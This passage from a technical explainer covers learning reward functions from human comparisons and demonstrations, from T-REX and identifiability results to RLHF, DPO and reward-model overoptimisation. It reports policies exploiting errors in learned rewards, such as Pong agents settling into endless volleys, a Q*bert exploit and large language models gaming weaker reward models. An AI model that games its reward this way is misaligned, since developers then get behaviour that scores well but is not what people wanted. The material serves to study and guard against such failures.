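Suppose only three trajectories are possible, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The expert produces them with probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. When the expert produces one of the first two, the probability that it is the first is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) ≈ 0.73. A judge who compares those two trajectories prefers the first with the same probability.

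With either demonstrations or comparisons, the program can look for the reward that makes the data most likely, but this is much harder with demonstrations. To make a demonstration more likely, training has to raise the reward along it relative to all the other trajectories, especially those that the current reward makes most probable. With four actions and 50 steps, there are about 10³⁰ action sequences. Practical methods avoid listing them by calculating how often an agent following the current reward would visit each state, but this requires knowledge of the environment. A comparison involves only two trajectories, both already recorded, so the program can fit the reward model without access to the environment. Phase one can therefore finish before any policy starts to train.

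The short denominator also has a disadvantage when a reward function gives an enormous score to a trajectory that was neither demonstrated nor compared. In the maximum-entropy model, that trajectory gets nearly all the probability and makes the demonstrations very unlikely, so training lowers its score. In the comparison model, the trajectory appears in no denominator, so its score has no effect on the loss. A reward model fitted to early clips of Hopper could therefore give endless tumbling an arbitrarily high score, unless the comparisons in its training data happened to prevent this.

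### Doing better than the demonstrations

The same freedom can help, because an unseen trajectory may be better than any recorded one. Classical methods fit a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a policy trained on that reward tends to copy the demonstrator's mistakes and do about as well. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) looked instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their algorithm, T-REX, uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward model to a ranking of demonstrations, which may all be poor. A single ranked pair is enough to rule out the all-zero reward, which would give both demonstrations the same total.

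The T-REX experiments covered eight Atari games. Each game had 12 demonstrations, recorded from an agent at different stages of its training and ranked by true score. These make only 66 pairs, but the program cut them into shorter pieces that kept the rank of the full demonstration, which gave 6,000 training pairs for most games. A new policy was then trained on the finished reward model with no further feedback, so T-REX is a single-pass offline pipeline. The new policy scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games.

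| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

These scores come from the best of three training runs, and the details are less encouraging. In Hero, the policy never scored a point. In Pong, the reward model came to reward long games that nobody clearly won or lost, much like the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw. In Q*bert, the policy got its huge score with a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, so the result is weak evidence that the reward model extrapolated well.

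T-REX's performance also depended partly on how its training pairs were chosen. When it paired pieces of two demonstrations, the piece from the better one never started earlier in the game than the piece from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random pairing, probably in part because it encourages rewards that increase as the game goes on. Such rewards suit most Atari games but may not suit other tasks.

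T-REX could learn from imperfect rankings. When people on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked the demonstrations, they agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best player in three of five games.

T-REX and the 2017 experiments did not need a near-optimal expert, but neither method guarantees that the reward model will extrapolate in the right direction.

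### What unlimited data would leave undetermined

Even with unlimited data, many reward functions can fit equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to the true reward would leave each kind of data the same, assuming that people follow the choice model exactly. Such a change is harmless if it also leaves the best policies the same.

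The best-known change of this sort is *potential shaping*. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the corridor, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, each step to the right earns an extra 1 and each step to the left loses 1. These extras add up to 4 on every route from the first square to the goal, including routes that double back, so they give the agent no reason to prefer one route to another. An expert would behave the same with either reward, so no number of demonstrations could show which one the expert had.

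Comparisons of segments could distinguish a reward given only at the goal from the shaped reward. Suppose one segment goes two steps right and another goes two steps left, and neither reaches the goal. If only the goal carries a reward, both segments total 0, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges will split evenly. With the shaped reward, the totals are 2 and −2, and the model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the first segment.

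The table summarises the results of Skalse and colleagues. A transition here is a move from one state to another by a particular action.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who never errs | Any change that keeps the expert's actions optimal in the states the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs as the choice model predicts | Potential shaping; how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes; rewards for transitions that the agent cannot reach |
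| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential; rewards for transitions that the agent cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noise-free comparisons of segments of any length | The overall scale and the rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, everything but the order and signs of the rewards |

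Noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than perfect ones. If judges never make mistakes, segments worth 0, 1 and 10 produce the same answers as segments worth 0, 9 and 10. The difference matters when choosing between the middle segment and an equal chance of getting the best or worst one. The gamble is worth 5 on average, which is better than a middle segment worth 1 but worse than one worth 9. Noisy judges reveal the size of the gaps because they choose the better of two segments about 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and almost always when it is 9. But this only works if mistakes follow the formula and there are enough answers to estimate how often they occur.

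Jeon and colleagues found that one demonstration can rule out more reward functions than one comparison. This is compatible with the table, because their result concerns a single piece of feedback, while the table describes which reward functions remain possible after unlimited feedback. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug on the floor. A comparison of two routes that both reach the goal shows only whether the person minds the robot walking on the rug. A demonstration also shows that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

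Most of the ambiguity in the table is harmless for finding the best policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues single out noise-free comparisons as the exception, since these may not determine how to choose between gambles. However, their analysis assumes that training finds the best policy. Real training often stops at a worse one, and two rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently.

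Ambiguity in a learned reward can be harmless in the original environment but cause errors when the environment changes. Suppose stepping on a patch of ice sends a robot left or right with equal probability, and both outcomes have a true reward of 0. A learned reward of +10 for sliding left and −10 for sliding right has the same average, so an expert would behave identically under either reward. If the floor then tilts and the robot always slides left, the learned reward for the step is +10 every time. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the environment's response to an action has changed, a reward learned from demonstrations can give that action any average value.

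The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the state that follows an action. Noisy comparisons of segments avoid this particular problem because they determine the reward for each possible outcome separately, but they don't determine it for outcomes that were impossible before the change. One remedy for demonstrations is to collect them under more varied conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

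### The constant that comparisons miss

The table's result for segments relies on comparisons between segments of different lengths, including between a single step and an empty segment. In practice, the two segments in a pair are usually the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step has no effect on the comparisons.

Whether the constant matters depends on how episodes end. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 5 steps gets 1, and one that wanders for all 100 steps gets 0. Now add 0.1 to every step. Reaching the goal in 5 steps earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while wandering earns 10. The new reward fits every comparison as well as the true one, but an agent trained on it learns to avoid the goal.

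A negative constant causes the opposite problem. With −0.1 per step, reaching a goal 12 steps away earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If the agent can end the episode in one step by entering a pit that has no penalty of its own, it earns −0.1, so it does better by jumping in.

If every episode lasts 100 steps, with the agent waiting at the goal once it arrives, the constant adds 10 to every episode's total reward. Reaching the goal earns 11 and wandering earns 10, so the order is correct again.

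Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their 2017 experiments. In the robot tasks, they replaced the events that would normally end an episode, such as the robot falling over, with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of episodes from the agent, so that the game seemed to continue without a break.

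Their stated reason was that the end of an episode reveals information about the task. If falling over ends the episode and most rewards are positive, an agent will learn to stay upright even if no judge asked for it. The change also protected the experiments from the problem of the constant. Knox and colleagues, who had seen dramatic effects of this problem in their own earlier experiments, suggest that poor results with variable-length episodes may partly explain why fixed lengths are so common in this research. Good results with fixed-length episodes are therefore weak evidence about tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails.

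Fitting the reward with the regret formula would also avoid the problem. A constant that changes which actions are best also changes the segments' regret, so the comparisons can provide evidence against it.

### Language-model training as inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same ideas to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the environment adds that token to the text. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". The only part of reinforcement learning still missing is the reward, because nothing in the text measures how helpful a reply was.

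A model can learn without a reward by copying people. Sun and van der Schaar regard both pre-training and fine-tuning on example replies as *behaviour cloning*, in which a model learns to take the action that the demonstrator took. Mistakes can compound, because each one may lead the model into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. If the model makes mistakes at a rate of ε in situations that the demonstrator visited, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. If the demonstrator can also correct the model in the situations that the model itself reaches, the number grows only in proportion to Tε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1.

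The other way is to infer the missing reward, usually from comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar count this as inverse reinforcement learning because it infers an underlying objective from human feedback. They also include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. If the policy is penalised for being too predictable or for moving away from its starting point, the reward function determines the probabilities that the best policy gives to different replies. The difference in reward between two replies can then be written in terms of those probabilities, and DPO adjusts the policy until the differences match people's choices.

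This rewriting works because of another undetermined constant. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding the same amount to the score of every reply to that prompt changes neither the predictions nor which reply is best. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons within prompts whether a reply that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a reply that scores 2 on another.

Language models can also learn a reward in the classical way, from demonstrations alone. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) describe each reply by a small set of features and train a simple classifier to distinguish expert replies from the model's own. The classifier supplies the reward, which improved results whether or not the model had already learned to copy example replies.

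Some researchers reserve the name for this classical case. Zhu and colleagues note that in inverse reinforcement learning, one only observes what a person does and never asks for a comparison. Christiano and colleagues present it as a method for when demonstrations are available, but they also say that their work could be seen as an instance of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward. In their version, the person can only state preferences. The choice of name matters little because the mathematics is the same either way.

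### Whether the method really learns a reward

A more serious objection is that the learned reward may not work as a reward function, which should describe the task well enough for a new agent to learn it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards can fail this test even when the agent trained alongside the reward model behaves well. They argue that a method that fails it has learned at most a policy, and that the reward model was only an aid in training that policy.

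McKinney and colleagues concede that this may not matter to someone who only needs a policy that works passably well in the exact training environment. That person can keep the policy and discard the reward model. There is a classical precedent in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward but still produces a policy that does nearly as well by that reward as the expert does. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy that matches the expert on every feature also matches the expert's return, whatever the weights are.

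The concession is reasonable, but people often want to reuse a reward model, perhaps to train a larger network, try a better algorithm or move to a new environment. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a reward model can also filter a language model's replies after training, if the developer has kept it. It is unclear, too, whether a language model's environment stays the same. Adding a token to a text always works the same way, but users keep sending new prompts.

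The concession doesn't apply to a single-pass offline pipeline. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy alongside the reward model, and judges kept comparing clips of the policy's current behaviour, so the reward model only had to be accurate for roughly the behaviour the policy had reached. In a single pass, the reward model is finished before any policy trains on it, and its rewards have to lead that policy all the way from its initial behaviour to the best behaviour that training can find. T-REX shows that this can work, as it did in seven of eight games. In Hero, however, one demonstration scored 13,235 points, but the policy trained on the finished reward model scored zero.

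## Phase two: training a policy on the learned reward

The second phase trains a policy using a reward model and a source of experience. The experience can come from a simulator, a fixed set of recordings, or text that a language model generates during training. The source affects how far the policy can move from the behaviour that people compared.

### Practice in a simulator

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, using the reward model's scores as the reward. For Atari, they used advantage actor-critic, in which a second network (the critic) predicts the return from each situation and the policy learns to favour actions that turn out better than predicted. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

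The reward model kept changing while the policy trained, so Christiano and colleagues preferred algorithms that cope well with such changes. The only setting they adjusted was the entropy bonus in the robot tasks, which rewards the policy for varying its actions. Without enough variety, a policy may keep repeating the same actions and never try the behaviour that a revised reward model scores highly.

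A single-pass offline pipeline freezes the reward model before training the policy, so the reward stays fixed and the second phase is ordinary reinforcement learning. But the policy can still reach states in the simulator where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

### Learning from recordings

Some robots can't safely practise by trial and error. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a method that needs no such practice in either phase. People compare segments from existing recordings. A reward model learned from these comparisons scores every step in the recordings, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm computes a policy from the scored data.

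An offline reinforcement learning algorithm has to be conservative. Suppose the robot in the recorded data always brakes before a wall. The data don't show what happens if it accelerates, so any estimate of the return from accelerating is a guess. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose returns are overestimated, and it can't correct those estimates by trying the actions.

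Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression, which copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. The weight is exp(A/τ), where A is how much better an action turned out than expected and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, an action with A = 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with A = 0, and an action with A = −1 counts about 0.37 times as much.

Even so, the policy can do things that nobody recorded. In one experiment, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between randomly chosen points in an open space. One of the researchers preferred clips in which it moved counter-clockwise. No recorded segment contained a full circle, but the trained policy circled the space indefinitely, because the algorithm could join pieces of different trajectories. All six participants in a pilot study also taught it this behaviour. In another experiment, the recordings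 showed a randomly moving cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 steps under the trained policy.

Shin and colleagues also checked how much the reward mattered on standard offline benchmarks. They trained policies with the true reward, with every reward set to the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. The table gives the policies' true returns for five of the 17 datasets.

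| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Half-Cheetah, random data | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Medium maze, many destinations | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

Only five of the 17 datasets showed a loss of 20% or more by the researchers' measure. When all rewards are zero, advantage-weighted regression weights every action equally and so simply copies the data, which works well if the data are good. The reward matters when the recordings are random or come from many different tasks.

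Success on most of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about the reward model. On the medium-quality Hopper data, for example, training on a learned reward closed 94% of the performance gap between a random policy and one trained on the true reward, while training on the constant reward closed 104%.

### Language models and the KL penalty

For a language model, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The reward model scores the response and the episode ends. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, usually a model that has already learned to copy good example responses, and looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

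r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

over the prompts and the policy's own responses. The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a charge for making a response more likely than the reference policy did, and its average is β times the KL divergence between the two policies. With β = 0.1, a response that has become a thousand times as likely costs about 0.69.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

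The best policy for this objective has a simple formula:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we write q(y|x) for the right-hand side, the objective becomes β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and q. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals q, so q is the best policy.

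Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small β lets it concentrate on the highest-scoring responses. A response that the reference policy would never give keeps a probability of zero, but one that it rarely gives can become the most likely. If the reference gave a fourth response one time in a million and the reward model scored it at 20, the best policy with β = 1 would choose it more than 99% of the time. The penalty alone therefore cannot prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model.

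In practice, nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. Developers have usually approximated the best policy with reinforcement learning instead, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small.

### The summarisation and InstructGPT pipelines

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. The policy and the reward model both started from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned by imitation. Some of this improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the preference for the trained models by about five percentage points, but people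 still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues called their method offline because they sent comparisons to people in large batches. But they alternated between collecting batches and retraining, and some of the summaries came from the current policy, so their method wasn't a single pass.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, which used about 13,000 prompts for example responses, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Judges ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt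 together. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text well. This greatly reduced the declines without making judges like the responses less. Judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

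InstructGPT's procedure allowed for repeated rounds of comparison, but most of the comparisons came from models trained only by imitation. It was therefore much closer to a single pass than the 2017 experiments were, and it worked well by its judges' standards. It probably helped that the model already wrote sensible responses, and so had less to learn than a robot that had never jumped.

### Merging the phases

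Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a person prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss becomes

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

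where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the loss from phase one, with the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, and does so most strongly for the pairs that the policy currently gets wrong.

Predicting a preference with probability 0.82 requires a difference of about 1.5 inside σ. With β = 0.1, the probability of the preferred response relative to the other must therefore rise by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3 million. Spread over 100 tokens, this is a rise of only about 16% per token.

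DPO needs no separate reward model, generates no text during training and avoids most of the tuning that PPO requires. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

But DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reference policy and the choice of β, and it still depends on a fixed set of comparisons. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each comparison. Both can become less likely without increasing the loss, as long as the preferred one's probability falls by a smaller factor. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the compared responses from the reference policy. For developers who reuse somebody else's comparisons, they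 suggest first training the reference policy on the preferred responses to reduce the distribution shift.

### The case for a separate reward model

In theory, fitting a reward model first should give no advantage over training the policy directly on the comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to, and text that the policy generates later adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both approaches lead to the same policy, however few comparisons there are, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

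Swamy and colleagues then compared the two approaches on Reddit summaries. Both used the same comparisons, the same starting model and the DPO loss. In the two-phase version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-phase version won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, and this margin held as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. The two-phase version could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons. The researchers call it online because the policy generates new text, but no person compared the new summaries, so it was still a single-pass offline pipeline.

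Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without walking through walls is good, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every square. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the comparisons may be enough to train a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the learned reward, which takes computation but no more human answers.

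Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summary about as well as one of the policy's size. Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy generated summaries during training made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't seem to come from the quantity of generated text. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the researchers made writing as easy as judging. For two-word summaries, the second phase added about one percentage point at most. It added nothing when the true reward measured word overlap with a particular human-written summary, since a model that has learned this summary well enough to judge by it could also generate it.

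This is good evidence for one task and one family of fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to be greater on tasks that require longer planning, but they did not test this.

### The case against

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) object to both phases. The first phase usually assumes that people compare total rewards, but the delivery-game experiments suggest that they compare regret. The second phase depends on reinforcement learning, which is often unstable over long tasks.

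Their alternative starts from the optimal advantage A, or negative regret. If the best policy also gets a bonus for varying its actions, then

A(s, a) = α ln π(a|s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The score of a segment is therefore the sum of α ln π(a|s) over its steps, with later steps discounted. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly. DPO is the special case in which each segment is one step long and both start in the same state.

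This approach also removes the undetermined constant that can make an agent avoid its goal or rush to end an episode. Adding the same amount to every step's score is impossible because the policy's action probabilities would no longer sum to 1.

Hejna and colleagues tested the direct method on six simulated robot manipulation tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, the direct method beat a two-phase method on five of the six. When policies worked from camera images instead of exact measurements, the two methods were about equal on most tasks. The direct method was also about 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters. However, a program produced the comparisons by estimating regret, so people's answers might not fit the method's assumptions as well.

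The results with real human comparisons were mixed. The direct method scored 109 on one Hopper dataset, compared with 89 for the two-phase method, but only 48 on a walking-robot dataset, compared with 72. The Hopper result is also hard to interpret because Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward worked about as well as the true one on the benchmark's mixed medium and expert data.

Hejna and colleagues also tried PPO with a learned reward, but it didn't consistently beat their method, even with millions of extra practice steps. This fits poorly with the idea that a separate reward model helps more on longer tasks. However, PPO was very sensitive to the size of the KL penalty, so it may not have performed at its best.

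Unseen behaviour remains a problem even without a reward model. When comparisons are limited, many policies fit them equally well, including some that often take actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of the rejected segment in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

### Combining comparisons with automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct, such as by comparing it with a known answer or running tests on code. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rewards from such checks as the dominant way to improve mathematical and logical reasoning. Comparisons remain useful for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as helpfulness and style.

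One way to combine automatically checkable rewards with human preferences is to train on them in turn. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained only on checkable rewards reasoned well but mixed languages in its answers. For the full version, the developers started with checkable rewards and later used example responses and preferences to improve its language. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar order for an NVIDIA model, with checkable rewards as the main stage and reinforcement learning from human feedback afterwards.

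The later stage can undo some of the earlier stage's work. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes another NVIDIA model, reports an attempt to train on preferences both with and without written-out reasoning. This slightly improved some test results but hurt instruction following so much that the earlier gains could not be fully recovered, so the model was trained on preferences only with reasoning turned on.

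Developers can also choose the reward according to the task. For prompts whose answers can be checked, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a checking program specific to each prompt. For other prompts, it uses a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it judges a response. The developers trained this model on pairwise preferences with essentially the Bradley–Terry loss. It compares each response with a fixed reference response.

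*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) relies less on comparisons. For tasks that are hard to check, it replaces the usual reward model with written criteria, which the policy itself learns to apply as a judge, and needs only a few human annotations. But the reward is then only as good as the judge, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this strong dependence as the drawback of written criteria.

When both kinds of reward apply to the same response, developers usually add them with fixed weights. A well-written wrong answer can then outscore a clumsy right one. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) instead rank responses by correctness first and use a preference-trained model only to order those that are equally correct. They report consistent improvements over standard methods in mathematics and two medical tasks.

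Automatic checks do not correct the reward model on the tasks that still need one. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies became larger and more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. A generative reward model reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so the developers built a new one from the same large model they were training. They also trained the policy in several rounds, looking for weaknesses after each round and collecting new data to address them.

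## Why a reward model fails outside its training data

A reward model learns from human comparisons of one set of behaviour, then has to score a different set, which policy training has pushed towards high scores. A short calculation shows why accuracy on the first set guarantees so little about the trained policy.

### Regret as three differences

Write J for a policy's average true return and Ĵ for its average return according to the reward model. Let "best" be the policy with the highest true return and "trained" the policy that phase two produces. The regret is J(best) − J(trained). Adding and subtracting the reward model's figures for both policies leaves it unchanged:

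regret = [J(best) − Ĵ(best)] + [Ĵ(best) − Ĵ(trained)] + [Ĵ(trained) − J(trained)]

The middle bracket compares the two policies by the reward model's own scores. Phase two looks for the policy with the highest score, so if it succeeds, the best policy can't score higher than the trained one, and the bracket is zero or negative. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger:

regret ≤ [J(best) − Ĵ(best)] + [Ĵ(trained) − J(trained)]

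The remainder is the amount by which the reward model underestimates the best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the trained one. If policy training does not reach the highest score, the remainder also includes that shortfall. Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, but it cancels as long as all episodes have the same length, because it lowers one amount by as much as it raises the other.

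Each of these returns is an average over what a particular policy does, so an error in the reward model matters in proportion to how often the best policy or the trained policy encounters it. But phase one weights errors by how often they occur in the compared clips, and the formula does not include that distribution.

Suppose that a robot can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Share of the data | True return | Learned return |
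|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 10 | 10 |
| Best | 1% | 12 | 12 |
| Strange | 0.1% | −30 | 20 |

The reward model's error on the strange behaviour is 50, but that behaviour makes up only 0.001 of the data, so it adds just 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 to the average error there. A policy trained on the learned returns will behave strangely all the time, so the average error on its behaviour is the full 50. The policy's regret is 12 − (−30) = 42, which is the sum of the three brackets, 0, −8 and 50.

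Held-out comparisons would hardly reveal the problem. Only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs include the strange behaviour, so getting all of them wrong lowers the reward model's accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. With 900 comparisons, the number used for Hopper's backflip, there is about a one-in-six chance that no pair includes the behaviour.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch* and identify the distribution shift during policy training as its main source. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but also that a mismatch is possible at any fixed level of error. Both can be true because the required accuracy depends on how rare the rarest behaviour that matters is in the data. In the example, if every behaviour makes up at least 0.1% of the data, an average error below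 0.0005 means that no single error exceeds 0.5. But a behaviour missing from the data can have any error. Coverage coefficients, which a later section explains, measure how rare the relevant behaviour is.

### Why training finds the errors

A policy that acted at random would rarely produce the strange behaviour. But training is a search for high scores, and a score can be high either because the behaviour is good or because the reward model overestimates it.

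Suppose the reward model scores 1,000 familiar behaviours almost exactly and 1,000 unfamiliar ones with errors of standard deviation 10. In both groups the true returns follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best familiar behaviour will typically have a score and a true return of about 3.2. The highest-scoring unfamiliar behaviour will score about 33, so training picks it, even though its true return will be about 0.3 on average.

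The last figure comes from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use for errors that are independent of the true reward. When both are normally distributed around zero,

expected true reward = score × var(true reward) / [var(true reward) + var(error)]

which here is about 33 × 1/101. The formula also shows that noise alone is not enough to do damage. If the errors had the same spread everywhere, a higher score would still mean a higher expected reward, and more training would bring smaller gains than promised but no losses. The trouble comes when errors are much larger in some places than in others, as they tend to be where the comparisons are thin.

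Restricting the policy to behaviour similar to the reward model's training data would avoid the overestimates, but it might also exclude the behaviour people want. If the reward model was trained only on clips of an untrained Hopper, a clean backflip is as far outside its training data as endless tumbling. The model may well score the backflip too low, and then the policy never learns it. This underestimate is the first bracket of the formula. It is harder to notice than an overestimate because nothing odd appears on the screen.

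### Comparisons made only at the start

Christiano and colleagues trained some Pong agents only on early comparisons, and these agents failed in roughly this way, sometimes falling into endless volleys. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, so mistaken judgments can't explain the result.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent visits change as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained agent presumably misses most balls, so clips of its play show many lost points and few scored ones. Suppose the reward model learned −1 for losing a point and 0 for winning one. An endless volley would then have a learned return of 0, the highest possible, and a true return of 0. A perfect 21–0 win would also have a learned return of 0, but a true return of 21. If training produced the endless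 volley, the reward model would value that policy correctly, and all 21 points of regret would come from underestimating the best policy.

The experiment tested the single-pass offline pipeline under unfavourable conditions, because the clips showed almost nothing that people want from a Pong player. The pipeline can do much better with recordings of more varied play, as T-REX did with demonstrations from different stages of an agent's training.

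### New agents on frozen reward models

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze reward models trained on much better data. Their agents began by imitating an expert player, and comparisons continued throughout training, up to 6,800 per game. In most experiments, a program generated these comparisons from the true score. For each of nine games, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

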